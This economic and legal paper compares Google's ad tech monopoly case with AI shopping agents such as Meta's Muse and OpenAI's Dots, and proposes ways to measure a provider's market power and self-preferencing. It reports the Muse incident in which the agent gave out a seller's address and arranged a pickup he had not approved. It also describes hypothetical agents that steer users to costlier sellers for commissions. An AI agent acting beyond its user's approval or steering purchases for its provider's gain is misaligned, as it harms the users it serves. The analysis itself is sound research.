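# Control over delegated AI decisions as a source of market power: how to detect it and which remedies apply

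## Delegated decisions in online advertising and in AI agents

A delegated decision is a choice that one party leaves to another, within limits the first party sets. For example, an investor may let a broker decide when to sell. The person who delegates is the client, whom economists and lawyers call the principal. Over the past two decades software has taken over many of these decisions, and a single company, the provider, often runs the software for a very large number of clients at once. This happened first in online advertising. AI agents are now bringing the same arrangement to ordinary shopping. They are software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as searching, negotiating, bidding or buying. In both cases the concern is that the provider may have market power, meaning it can worsen prices or terms without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable.

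In *The Coasean Singularity*, a survey of the economics of AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that people may delegate because an agent's time is worth less than their own or because the agent is better at the task. They expect people to use AI agents even when the agents' decisions are slightly worse, because delegating saves so much effort. This is reasonable for the client, but it also lets a provider make slightly worse choices without losing the client.

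The provider in this position controls which options are considered, and therefore which sellers have a chance of a sale. It also controls what the buyer and seller know about each other, such as the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept, and it sets the rule for choosing the winner.

A dishonest estate agent can act against the interests of only a few families, but AI agents that buy for everyone can distort a whole market, as *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains. If these agents get their clients' wishes slightly wrong, each client ends up with a somewhat worse basket of goods. Market prices still reflect what people want, provided that each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If the agents all lean the same way, for instance toward certain marketplaces, the mistakes add up and prices drift away from what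 people want. Mistakes are unlikely to be independent when one company runs the agents, because one change to the software reaches every client.

The same pooling can benefit clients. Hadfield and Koh describe economic models in which agents' distorted choices push sellers' prices down, sometimes by enough to leave consumers better off despite the bad picks. So a gap between what a client wanted and what the agent chose is not by itself evidence of exploitation.

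### One advertising space, from page load to advertisement

When someone opens a recipe on a newspaper's website, the page loads with an empty ad space. Code in the page contacts the newspaper's publisher ad server, the tool a website uses to decide which advertisement fills each space. Google's was called DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP). The ad server checks whether the newspaper has already promised the space to an advertiser, such as a supermarket that bought 100,000 displays at a fixed price. If not, it offers the space to an ad exchange, a marketplace that auctions advertising space in real time. Google's exchange is AdX. The offer includes a price floor, the lowest price the newspaper will accept.

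The exchange sends buying tools the page, the size of the ad space, the reader's rough location, and often an identifier that lets a tool recognise the reader from earlier visits. The tools bid on behalf of advertisers, who set a budget and an audience in advance and take no part in the individual auction. Google ran one such tool for large advertisers and another, AdWords, mostly for smaller ones. (Google renamed AdWords Google Ads in 2018, but the court kept the old name.) The exchange discards bids below the floor, picks the highest remaining bid and reports the result to the ad server, which fills the space. The whole process usually takes a fraction of a second.

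Each intermediary keeps a share of the money, called its take rate. Suppose an advertiser pays $10 for a thousand displays and the buying tool keeps 15 percent, so $8.50 reaches the exchange as a bid. If the exchange then charges 20 percent, as AdX did for years, it keeps $1.70 and the newspaper gets $6.80. Fees in this example total 32 percent of what the advertiser paid. The federal court in Virginia that heard the US government's case against Google put the actual range at 20 to 40 percent.

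The fee also affects who wins. If the newspaper requires at least $6, the $6.80 meets that minimum. If the exchange charged 30 percent, it would have only $5.95 to pass on, and the same advertiser would lose the space. Hardly anyone can see the whole calculation. The advertiser knows that it paid $10, and the newspaper knows that it received $6.80. Google had access to all of it because it owned the ad server, the exchange and the buying tool.

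Websites found a partial way around this. Ad servers used to offer a space to exchanges one at a time, in an order based on past average prices, a method known as the waterfall. An exchange near the top could win with $3 even if another further down would have paid $5, because the ad server never offered the space to the second exchange. In the mid-2010s publishers turned to header bidding, which collects live bids from several exchanges outside Google's system. Code in the page's header, which the browser reads before the rest of the page, requests bids from all the exchanges at once, and the highest bid then goes to the ad server as a price to beat.

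Header bidding took engineering work and could slow pages down. It let more exchanges make offers, but on sites that used DFP, the final comparison still took place inside DFP, under rules that Google wrote.

In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges for display advertising on the open web, meaning ordinary websites rather than services such as Facebook that sell their own ad space with their own tools. She also ruled that Google had illegally tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX, because a website that wanted live bids from AdX effectively had to use DFP as well. The government failed to prove a monopoly in a third market, the networks through which advertisers buy. In September 2026 the court declined to break Google up and instead ordered rules of conduct.

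### The agents that can buy things in late 2026

Two consumer agents matter most here, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Meta released Muse in the US and Canada on September 8, 2026, with a free tier and paid plans at $20 and $100 a month. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that runs on its own secure computer with its own browser and works across the apps a person uses every day. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for the vast majority of users (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026).

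Adoption was quick. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on October 21 that more than 10 million people had set up a Muse agent (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was over $200. By November 9, the count had passed 11 million (Ingham, 2026, *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*). Zuckerberg said a quarter of adopters used Muse daily, or about 2.5 million people in October. That is a small fraction of the 3.64 billion people who use at least one of Meta's apps on an average day (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*), but those daily app users are also the people to whom Meta can most easily offer Muse.

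Dots are agents inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that on December 2 OpenAI extended them from its $100 plan to its $20 plan, and to Europe. OpenAI counts 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026), but that figure gives little indication of how many people let an agent spend money. ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment service for agents, launched in November only for US subscribers to the $100 plan.

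For now, both companies require the user to approve each payment. Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (2026) explains that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint check. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that every purchase through Muse needs its own approval, even where the shopper has connected the store and saved a payment method. In Muse, permission to read email is also separate from permission to send it.

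When an AI agent needs approval to buy, the user keeps the payment decision but delegates most of the search. For example, someone asks Muse for a pair of shoes in time for a birthday and closes the app. Muse compares shops, sizes and delivery dates and proposes an order. The shopper can reject the order, but sees little of the shops that Muse passed over.

Approval at the checkout also doesn't cover actions other than purchases. In late September a Toronto man, Matt Robb, used Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sood's *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026) recounts that Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that someone was coming. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace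 Replies* (2026) traces the mix-up to a standing setting that let Muse answer Marketplace messages. Robb had expected to approve a visit separately.

The limits on AI agents' purchases will probably loosen. Constantin writes that OpenAI expects users, over time, to let agents handle purchases entirely, within caps on spending, categories or time periods. Public opinion may slow this, because most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money, as Sataua noted in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (2026) three days after Muse appeared. Since then, however, the people who signed up for Muse have used it for shopping more than for anything else.

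### Matching the roles

Most of the advertising chain has a counterpart in agent shopping, though some of the counterparts barely exist yet.

| Role | Display advertising | AI agents, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts for the buyer | AdWords and rival buying tools | Muse, Dots |
| Acts for the seller | Publisher ad server (DFP) | Mostly the shop's own website; in future, the shop's own agent |
| Place where they meet | Ad exchange (AdX) | Retail sites, and marketplaces such as Facebook Marketplace |
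| Buyer's limit | Budget set in advance | Approval of each purchase; spending caps later |
| Seller's limit | Price floor | Listed price, or the least a seller will take |
| Intermediary's income | Take rate on each sale | Subscriptions; Meta also plans a fee on sellers |
| Way around the provider | Header bidding | A second agent, or shopping by hand |

Google's strength came from filling several of these roles at once. Among the agent providers, Meta seems closest to doing the same. In the keyboard sale, it ran both the agent that acted for Robb and the marketplace where the buyer found the listing. Zuckerberg plans to charge businesses when Muse helps them complete a sale, so sellers would provide part of the revenue from an agent that works for shoppers. Osmonbekov also reports that Meta is developing a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how consumers' agents deal with businesses'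 agents, with partners including Shopify and Walmart. Osmonbekov thinks delegated shopping gives Meta more influence over which sellers people discover.

OpenAI controls less of the chain. It takes no cut of wallet purchases for now, and the businesses keep control of pricing, delivery and returns. But it has started to invite sellers to join, with business profiles in ChatGPT and a guide to uploading product listings.

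The comparison between online advertising and AI agents is weakest on the legal side. A shopping agent most resembles AdWords, since both act for buyers, but the government failed to prove a monopoly on the buyers' side of advertising. It did prove monopolies on the sellers' side and in the exchange, the two areas where agent providers have built the least so far.

### Loose instructions and stated budgets

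Advertising tools and AI agents differ in the instructions they receive. An advertiser gives a bidding tool a budget and a goal that software can count, such as clicks or sales per dollar. A shopper tells Muse to find a present for a sister who likes gardening. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two problems with such an instruction. The client may be unable to state all of their preferences, or the agent may misread the ones they did state. The risk grows with the number of things the client cares about. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price soon, while someone buying one cares about many things, such as the commute, the schools, the layout and the age of the building. Shopping is usually more like buying a house than selling one.

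This makes a biased choice much harder to spot. Bids in an advertising auction are sums of money, so if $3 beats $5, somebody can ask why. But a pair of shoes that costs $8 more and arrives a day earlier may well be the right pair. A provider could favour a particular shop while staying within reasonable readings of the shopper's instruction, and the shopper would still see an acceptable pair of shoes. It would not need to change the instruction either. Hadfield and Koh note that providers add filters and system prompts, which are standing instructions that users generally can't see.

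The difference is one of degree, because Google also sells automated campaigns in which the advertiser sets a goal and a budget and the software decides the rest. The advertiser is also not always better off. A shopper can examine a $200 order before approving it, while no advertiser can inspect millions of auctions one by one. But the advertiser gets enough results to compare this month's cost per sale with last month's or with a rival tool's, whereas a shopper who bought one pair of shoes has nothing to compare the purchase with.

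## Deciding whether a provider has market power

Having many clients does not by itself give a provider market power, because the clients may leave as soon as the service gets worse. A provider can also gain power over people who are not its clients. Google gained much of its power in advertising this way, because controlling where AdWords advertisers' money went let it charge websites high fees.

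### How AdWords strengthened AdX

Judge Brinkema's opinion in *United States v. Google LLC* (2025) traces this back to ad networks, early services that signed up advertisers and websites and matched them. Advertisers joined Google's network through AdWords, and websites joined through AdSense. Larger advertisers later moved to tools that gave them more control over where, when and to whom their ads appeared, while smaller ones mostly stayed with the networks. A florist with a small budget is unlikely to run several bidding systems, so a website that wanted to sell ad space to the florist usually had to do so through AdWords.

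Google restricted AdWords to bidding almost exclusively on AdX, and advertisers left the choice of exchange to Google's software. As a result, a website that wanted these advertisers' bids had to sell through AdX.

A simplified example shows how AdX can charge a higher fee when AdWords bids only there. Suppose a website must pick one exchange for an ad space. AdX attracts bids of $2.00 per thousand displays, while a rival without the AdWords advertisers attracts $1.50. AdX keeps 20 percent and passes on $1.60. The rival keeps 10 percent and passes on $1.35, so the website chooses AdX even though its fee is twice as high. Even if the rival charged nothing, it could offer only $1.50. Now suppose AdWords bids on both exchanges and each attracts $2.00. The rival passes on $1.80, and AdX has to cut its fee to 10 percent to keep the website.

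Google's own staff forecast that AdX would lose 20 to 30 percent of its publishers if AdWords were opened to other exchanges, and the court's evidence included a remark that the 20 percent fee "would crater". Staff who wanted to keep the restriction had some reason to exaggerate the harm from lifting it, so the exact figures may be too high. But the forecast is strong evidence that Google knew many publishers stayed for the AdWords bids rather than for AdX itself.

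The restriction probably hurt advertisers too, because a buying tool that served only their interests would have bid on any exchange where the same ad space was cheaper. The equivalent warning sign for AI agents is an agent that ignores cheaper places to buy when its provider owns, or earns money from, the place it uses.

### The evidence of monopoly in advertising

Courts can infer monopoly power from a large, lasting market share that rivals can't easily erode. They can also look for direct signs, such as a company that keeps its price well above its rivals' without losing customers. Judge Brinkema had both kinds of evidence in the Google ad tech case.

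DFP had 91 percent of the market for publisher ad servers, enough to infer a monopoly with little dispute. AdX was a harder case because its share ranged from 54 to 65 percent, and American courts have usually required around 70 percent or more to infer a monopoly from share alone. But AdX was about nine times the size of the next largest exchange, so no competitor could offer a website a comparable pool of bidders.

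AdX's fees strengthened the case that it had market power. AdX charged about 20 percent when rivals charged about 10, and one rival that experimented with charging no fee still failed to win much business from AdX. In most markets, a company that charges twice as much as its competitors loses customers quickly.

A high fee can also reflect a better product, and customers who prefer a better product will ignore a rival's discount. The zero-fee experiment therefore can't separate quality from captive demand. The internal forecast is more useful. It predicted that AdX would lose up to 30 percent of its websites if AdWords could bid elsewhere, and websites that used AdX for its quality would have stayed.

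Publishers also found it hard to change ad servers. A publisher that left DFP would have to move its existing advertising contracts, rebuild its reports and retrain its staff while advertisements kept running. It would also lose live bids from AdX, because Google tied the two products together. These obstacles explain how DFP could keep its share even if some publishers were unhappy with it.

### Why the government lost on the buyers' side

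The government also alleged that Google had a monopoly in "open-web display advertiser ad networks", meaning tools like AdWords. The court found that the government had not proved that this was a market, so Google's share of it did not decide the claim.

In antitrust law, a market is a group of products that customers treat as reasonable substitutes. Economists often test a proposed market by imagining that one company controls every product in it and raises the price by about 5 percent. If so many customers would switch to products outside the group that the increase would be unprofitable, the group is too narrow.

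The government's proposed market was narrow, which made it hard to show where the market ended. It covered only the advertisers' half of networks that also signed up websites, and only display advertisements on the open web. An advertiser with an AdWords account could spend the same budget on search results or YouTube, and larger advertisers could buy the same open-web space with other tools.

Google's advertising business could look competitive to an advertiser but not to a newspaper, because websites had fewer substitutes. A newspaper needs an ad server and an exchange that can sell space on its own pages, while Facebook's advertising tools sell space on Facebook.

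A case about shopping agents could fail for the same reason as the AdWords claim. Someone who dislikes Muse can try Dots, use a search engine or go straight to a shop's website. A regulator who claims that a provider has monopolised "shopping agents" would have to explain why none of these is a reasonable substitute, even though most people still shop without an agent.

The sellers' side looks like a more promising place to find market power. A provider has little power over a shop if customers who use its agent still see advertisements and visit shops' websites, but it may have a great deal if they have stopped looking for themselves and the shop has no other way to reach them. However, American courts rarely accept a market made up of one company's customers, so a regulator would need evidence about several agents or about sellers' other routes to buyers.

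A provider could also argue that a court must weigh the effects on sellers and shoppers together. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court treated a card company's services to shops and to cardholders as a single product, so the government had to show harm across both groups, and higher fees for shops were not enough. Google made a related argument about advertising, and Judge Brinkema rejected it. The argument may be stronger for an agent that charges a seller on each completed sale, since this is much like a card fee. A regulator should therefore measure what shoppers gain from the agent as well as what sellers pay.

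### Measure delegated purchases, not users

Figures on AI shopping give very different impressions of its size. Nearly half of online shoppers now use AI before buying, according to PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* (2026), but EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) forecasts that AI-driven commerce will make up only about 3 percent of US online sales this year, or less than $50 billion. The gap is large partly because someone who asks a chatbot about dishwashers and then buys one at a shop counts as an AI user, although the AI didn't decide where the money went.

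Growth figures can mislead as well. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the security company Cheq recorded a hundredfold rise in traffic from agents. Cheq sells checks on such agents, so it may benefit from high figures, and traffic is a poor measure of purchases. An agent that compares shoes at 20 shops makes at least 20 visits and buys at most one pair. Orders are a better measure. *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (Jarboe, 2026) notes that AI shopping orders have grown 15-fold on Shopify, which runs online shops for many smaller sellers. However, orders that have grown 15-fold from a tiny base can still be a small share of sales.

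The best starting point for assessing market power is the value of purchases in which the agent chose the seller. An agent such as Muse controls very little of the decision when a customer tells it to reorder the same coffee from the same roaster, but most of it when the customer asks for a gift for someone who likes gardening. A regulator could ask each provider for a sample of instructions and orders, then count separately the orders in which the customer named the seller.

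Meta's published numbers show how much the missing data matters. If each of the 10 million people who had set up Muse by October bought one $200 item a month, they would spend $24 billion a year. That is about half of EMARKETER's figure for AI-driven commerce, but only about 1.5 percent of all US online sales. If only the 2.5 million daily users bought that often, the total would be $6 billion, or less than half a percent of online sales. (Both estimates ignore the fact that some of these users are in Canada.)

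Meta might have half of one possible market and almost none of another. A regulator should settle which sellers and purchases belong in the market before calculating anyone's share, because otherwise it is easy to choose the market that gives the desired answer.

The share may also change quickly. EMARKETER projects that AI-driven commerce will reach nearly $300 billion by 2030, about 15 percent of US online sales. A provider that is unimportant to most sellers today could matter a lot to them by then. The forecast is weak evidence of market power now, but it is a good reason to start collecting purchase data.

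### Check whether clients can leave

If people regularly use two or three agents, each provider has less power. A shop that refuses one agent can still reach the same customers through another. Customers who use several agents can also compare the agents' choices, which makes a bad one easier to notice.

The share of a client's agent-driven spending that goes through their main agent is a better measure than whether they have more than one agent installed. A shopper might have Muse and Dots on the same phone but give every purchase to Muse. Card networks should be able to help supply this figure, because they issue the substitute card numbers that agents use to pay. Providers could not easily supply it, since each sees only its own orders.

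The results may also differ by type of client. In advertising, large buyers had the staff to use several tools, but small ones generally did not. An average across all advertisers would have hidden the small buyers' dependence, which gave Google its leverage. With shopping agents, the dependent group might be people who have connected their email, calendar and shop accounts to a single agent, even if most casual users switch freely.

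The next challenge for agent providers is to persuade shoppers to hand over their passwords, inbox and payment method, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026). Handing these over is a considerable commitment, so a shopper who has done it once may not want to do it again for another provider.

A client who switches agents can re-enter a card in a few minutes. Permissions take longer, because the client has to reconnect each shop and account to the new agent and decide again what it may do there. Memory is likely to be the hardest part to move. After a year, an agent may have stored the client's shoe size, which brands they returned and how much they usually spend on a present. If the client can't export this information, the new agent has to collect it again.

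A regulator can measure how hard it is to switch agents by having a group of clients move from one agent to another. It should record how long the move takes, then give both agents the same ordinary tasks and count how often clients have to correct each one. The new agent will probably do worse at first. The number of weeks it takes to catch up is a reasonable measure of how much clients lose when they give up the old agent's memory.

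Even a small switching cost can protect a provider. Suppose a client spends $2,400 a year through an agent, and switching to another would take an hour that they value at $30. If the agent makes their purchases 1 percent more expensive, it costs them $24 a year. Switching isn't worthwhile if they expect to use an agent for only one more year. Over two years it is, but only if they notice the extra cost, and a client who never sees the cheaper options probably won't.

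Current usage figures don't show how many people switch between agents or use more than one, so it's hard to say whether Muse's 10 million users are loyal or are trying a new app.

### Check whether sellers can refuse

A provider that charges sellers a commission has power over them if they would lose too many sales by refusing its agent. This depends mostly on what the agent's clients do when a shop is missing. Some will buy from the shop's own website, while others will accept whatever the agent offers from a competitor.

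Suppose a seller earns a margin *m* on each sale, meaning the share of the price left after the costs of making that sale. Let *r* be the fraction of its agent-driven sales that it would keep if it refused the agent, and let *c* be the commission. On each dollar of agent-driven sales, the seller earns *m* − *c* if it accepts and *rm* if it refuses. It therefore accepts as long as

*m* − *c* ≥ *rm*, which means *c* ≤ (1 − *r*)*m*.

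A seller with a 25 percent margin earns $50 on a $200 order before any commission. If it would keep only one in five of these orders after refusing to pay the commission, refusing is worth an average of $10 per order, so it will pay up to $40, or 20 percent, to stay with the provider. If it would keep four in five, refusing is worth $40, and it will pay at most $10, or 5 percent.

| Share of sales kept after refusing (*r*) | Highest commission at a 25% margin | Highest commission at a 10% margin |
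|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 2% |

These are the most a seller would pay, and the actual commission may be lower. The provider also loses when a shop leaves, because its clients get a worse choice. A large retailer that shoppers expect to find can use this to bargain for a lower commission, while a small shop that sells the same phone chargers as fifty others has much less bargaining power.

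The commission a provider can charge depends as much on the seller's margin as on the provider's control over shoppers. A website spends very little to show one more advertisement, so nearly all the money it receives is margin, and it can pay a 20 percent fee and still be better off. A grocer with a 10 percent margin would lose money on every sale at that fee. A lower commission than AdX charged therefore would not show that a shopping agent has less market power. Comparing the commission with the seller's margin would be more useful.

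*r* also depends on what other sellers do. If one shoe shop refuses Muse while its competitors accept, Muse can send its customers to them and the shop loses most of those sales. If all the shoe shops refuse, Muse has no shoes to offer and its customers will look elsewhere. Each shop may therefore agree to a commission that all of them would prefer to reject. A regulator should estimate *r* for one seller acting alone, because that is the choice each seller faces.

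The easiest way to estimate *r* is to look at cases in which a seller becomes unavailable through an agent, for example because of a technical fault or a contract dispute. If the seller loses 100 orders a day from the agent and its direct sales rise by 40 orders a day, *r* is about 0.4. A seller could also run a trial in which it refuses the agent in some regions and accepts it in others. A short interruption will tend to understate the seller's losses, since a customer may wait a day for a favourite shop but find another one after a month.

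Some sellers can clearly refuse AI agents today. Retailers disagree about how far to admit them, and Amazon blocks outside ones, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Amazon can do this because millions of people will go to its site anyway. A small shop on Shopify can't assume that, so Amazon's refusal is weak evidence of whether smaller sellers have a choice.

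For now, even small sellers have some protection because agents are still unreliable at completing purchases. Jarboe reports that the testing company QAwerk found that checkout, product data and refunds were not ready for agents. When an agent fails to complete an order, the shopper may go to the shop directly, and the shop keeps the sale without paying a commission. This protection will weaken as agents improve.

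### Does a larger agent get more powerful?

The commission formula does not include the number of clients an agent has, so for the same *r*, an agent that brings a shop 3 percent of its sales can charge the same rate as one that brings it 30 percent. However, some economists and lawyers think that size itself will give agents more power. Agranat and Gal (2025) make this argument in the most detail, in *Fueling Concentration*.

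Bargaining power may be a greater barrier to new AI companies than data. Companies can copy or buy many kinds of data, and more data helps less and less after a certain point. But when many shoppers let one agent decide where to buy, the agent can get better terms from sellers by threatening to take all of that business elsewhere. Better terms attract more shoppers, which strengthens the threat. New users choose the agent that already has the most users, and existing users of smaller agents switch to it. Eventually, a few very large agents may remain, and new companies would struggle to enter.

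Agranat and Gal give the example of an agent that represents 25 percent of the buyers at Target, an American retail chain. That share is too small for most monopoly laws to apply, but they think Target may give in to the agent because it would otherwise lose a large part of its sales. With the same share, the agent has far more power if few of its buyers would go to Target anyway. Target loses 20 percent of its sales if 20 percent of them would, but only 5 percent if 80 percent would.

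Size could still matter for reasons that the formula leaves out. A retailer that loses 20 percent of its sales may lose bulk discounts from its own suppliers, which lowers its margin on everything else. It may also be unable to cover its rent. A large provider with many shops to choose from will lose little if one leaves.

Agranat and Gal also worry about agents that combine small shares in several markets, such as 20 percent of flashlight buyers, 15 percent of tomato buyers and 10 percent of mug buyers. Combining these shares gives the agent more power only if losing one product affects a shop's sales of another, for instance because shoppers want to buy their tomatoes and mugs in one order. Otherwise, if the agent threatens to withdraw from all three markets, the most a shop will pay is the sum of what it would pay to keep each one. A regulator should look for evidence of such a link before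 adding up shares from different markets.

The main reply to Agranat and Gal is that new agents can still enter quickly. Ten days after its launch, Muse passed ChatGPT to reach the top of Apple's app ranking, even though ChatGPT had far more users. This suggests that having many users is not enough to keep competitors out.

This is good evidence that the market is unsettled, but Meta could offer Muse to its billions of existing users, so its success shows little about whether a small company could do the same. App rankings also reflect recent downloads more than lasting use. The cycle that Agranat and Gal describe has probably not started yet, because agents handle too few purchases to get special terms from sellers. Their paper is a theoretical argument that predates Muse, and neither side can settle the question with adoption figures from Muse's first weeks.

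A regulator can test their argument. If bargaining power is what attracts users, clients of larger agents should pay less for the same product from the same seller, provided that the agent's provider passes its gains on to them. Meta plans to charge sellers when Muse helps to complete a sale, and if it keeps that money, shoppers have no new reason to choose Muse. A provider could also pass on the savings while it is growing and keep them once its competitors have gone. A regulator should therefore collect both commissions and prices over time, because a single year of low prices could be consistent with either lasting or temporary savings.

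Clients who use several agents would slow the cycle, because an agent can't credibly threaten to withhold a shopper who also uses its competitor. This is another reason to measure how people divide their purchases among agents, since the result helps in assessing both a provider's current power and the likelihood that that power will grow.

Some effects would also be good for shoppers. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents can search more easily than people and may know more about the products, both of which can force sellers to compete harder. An agent that bargains on behalf of many shoppers could also get better terms from a dominant retailer. Agranat and Gal acknowledge the economist Joseph Harrington's objection to punishing agents for growth that comes from serving their users well, but reply that shoppers might not keep the benefits once a few providers dominate.

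Market power is not illegal in itself. Under American law, a company that gains a monopoly by offering a better product can usually charge what it likes. Agranat and Gal note that even countries that ban exploitative prices enforce the ban only in extreme cases. A regulator that finds a provider has market power still has to show that the provider did something unlawful to gain, keep or extend that power.

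## Testing whether an agent favours its provider or those who pay it

A provider with market power can abuse it by steering clients to its own products, a practice known as self-preferencing. Google did this to websites through First Look, a feature of its ad server, and Judge Brinkema ruled against the company over it. She did not rule against Google over another programme, Project Poirot, although it also moved money from rival exchanges to Google's own exchange, AdX.

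### First Look and Project Poirot

First Look gave AdX the first chance to buy each ad space on sites that used DFP. AdX had to beat a minimum price, usually based on the average that other exchanges had paid. If it did, DFP sold it the space without seeking other live bids. In one example from the case, AdX could win a space for $1.07 per thousand displays while rival exchanges offered $1.10 and $1.08. The website lost 3 cents per thousand displays, just under 3 percent of what it could have earned, and the exchange that offered $1.10 lost the sale.

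Google's defence was that First Look raised publishers' revenue, and compared with the waterfall it probably did. For example, if the next exchange in line paid $1.05 on average, First Look would let AdX pay the website $1.07 instead.

Judge Brinkema did not accept that this gain justified the preference. The gain came from AdX's live bid. DFP could have collected live bids from the other exchanges too, as header bidding later showed, and the website would then have received $1.10. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*, published before the court released the full terms, reports that the September 2026 order bans First Look for ad space on the open web.

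A provider of AI agents could make the same defence by pointing out that its agent finds better deals than people find by hand. This could be true even if the agent chooses the provider's own shop in every close decision. A better test is to compare the agent with a version of it that doesn't favour the provider's shop.

Project Poirot concerned DV360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers. Ad exchanges traditionally ran second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. An advertiser who values a space at $5 can safely bid $5, because if the next bid is $3, it pays $3. Some exchanges quietly began to charge winners more than the second price, so an advertiser who bid $5 might pay close to $5 for a space it could have had for just over $3. Google used Poirot to detect these exchanges and lower DV360's bids on them.

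DV360's advertisers then spent 9 percent more on AdX and 10 percent less on other exchanges. OpenX, a rival exchange, suffered a 40 percent loss. Judge Brinkema still excused Poirot because it protected advertisers from paying too much, which is what a buying tool is supposed to do.

The size of the cuts gives some reason to doubt that they protected advertisers. Digiday's *How Google took control over online advertising* reports that Google's bids into rival exchanges fell by 10 to 40 percent at first and eventually by as much as 90 percent. After a 90 percent cut, an advertiser who values a space at $5 bids 50 cents and loses many auctions it would have been happy to win. A cut that deep protects the advertiser only if the exchange is very unreliable or the same space is available elsewhere for less.

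Google's rivals still dispute the programme's purpose. In a lawsuit filed four months after the ruling, OpenX (2025) alleged that Google meant Poirot to crush header bidding. PubMatic's *Amended Complaint* (2026) also lists Poirot as anticompetitive conduct. Both companies lost business, and no court has yet accepted their allegations.

Rival exchanges lost sales under both First Look and Poirot, so whether a provider favoured itself can't be judged from a rival's losses. The effect on the client is more informative. First Look sold a website's space for less than someone else would have paid, while Poirot helped advertisers avoid overpaying.

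A regulator should also check whether the provider applies the same rule to its own auctions. If AdX had started to charge winners their full bids, a tool that worked for advertisers would have lowered its bids there too. If the tool had kept its AdX bids unchanged, the rule would have protected Google's exchange rather than its clients. The regulator can test this by asking for the rule and running it on records of the provider's auctions.

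### How commissions distort advice

A provider can also favour a seller that it doesn't own, if the seller pays. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys it at $450 because the provider has a deal with that seller. The user stays within budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer.

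Economists have studied the same problem among human advisers, such as insurance brokers. In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012), Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani modelled an adviser who collects commissions from sellers but also cares whether the product suits the customer, for instance because unhappy customers leave. In simplified form, let *d* be what the client loses by taking the worse offer, let *c* be the extra commission it pays, and let *w* be what each dollar of the client's loss costs the adviser. The adviser recommends the worse offer when

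*c* > *wd*.

In the example above, *d* is $25. If *w* is 0.1, meaning that the provider expects to lose 10 cents of future business for every dollar its client loses, steering the client costs the provider $2.50. A 1 percent commission on the $450 sale is $4.50, which is enough to change the recommendation. If *w* is 0.5, the seller would have to pay more than $12.50, or nearly 3 percent.

AI agents probably have a low *w* because clients rarely see the offers that the agent rejected. Market power lowers *w* further, since even clients who notice a bad choice may find it too much trouble to leave. A provider's commission rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how much the commission distorts the agent's choices.

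Commissions are not always harmful. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, a seller with lower costs can afford to pay a higher commission, so commissions may push the adviser towards products that are cheaper to supply. Capping commissions or forcing advisers to disclose them can weaken this effect. This defence of commissions is reasonable when two products suit the client equally well, but it is weaker for the $450 purchase because the client paid more for the same item. The seller may have been able to pay the larger commission only because it charged a higher price.

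It also matters whether the favoured seller responds by treating customers better or worse. Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor's *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (2019) distinguishes cases in which the interests of sellers and customers align from cases in which they conflict. They usually conflict over price, because a shop that knows it will be recommended anyway can charge more. But a free news site funded by advertising may profit from better articles because they keep readers on the site. If an intermediary sends it more readers, it has more reason to invest in good articles, and readers can end up better off. Most purchases through shopping agents are closer to the shop example.

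Sellers may also compete for the agent's recommendation with commissions instead of low prices. Tat-How Teh and Julian Wright analyse this in *Intermediation and Steering* (2022). Suppose a shop can give up $10 of its profit on a pair of shoes. If the agent gives most weight to price, the shop wins more sales by charging $10 less, but if the agent gives most weight to commissions, the shop does better by paying the $10 to the provider. Once every shop does this, shoes cost $10 more than they could have, and the provider keeps the $10.

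The effect of commissions on prices is hard to detect from the agent's choices. If all the shops pay the same $10 commission, the agent has no reason to favour one of them and may choose the best product fairly, but the shopper still pays too much. A regulator would have to compare prices with those of shops that pay no commission, or with prices before the commissions began.

### The duty of loyalty

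American law already bars this kind of payment when the agent is a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that courts often follow, requires agents to act loyally for the client's benefit in everything connected with their work and forbids them to use their position to collect a benefit from someone else. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. If the agent finds them for $9,000, the agent can't bill the client for $10,000 and keep the difference. A human broker who sold a newspaper's ad space to the broker's own firm for $1.07, when $1.10 was on offer, would probably break the same rule.

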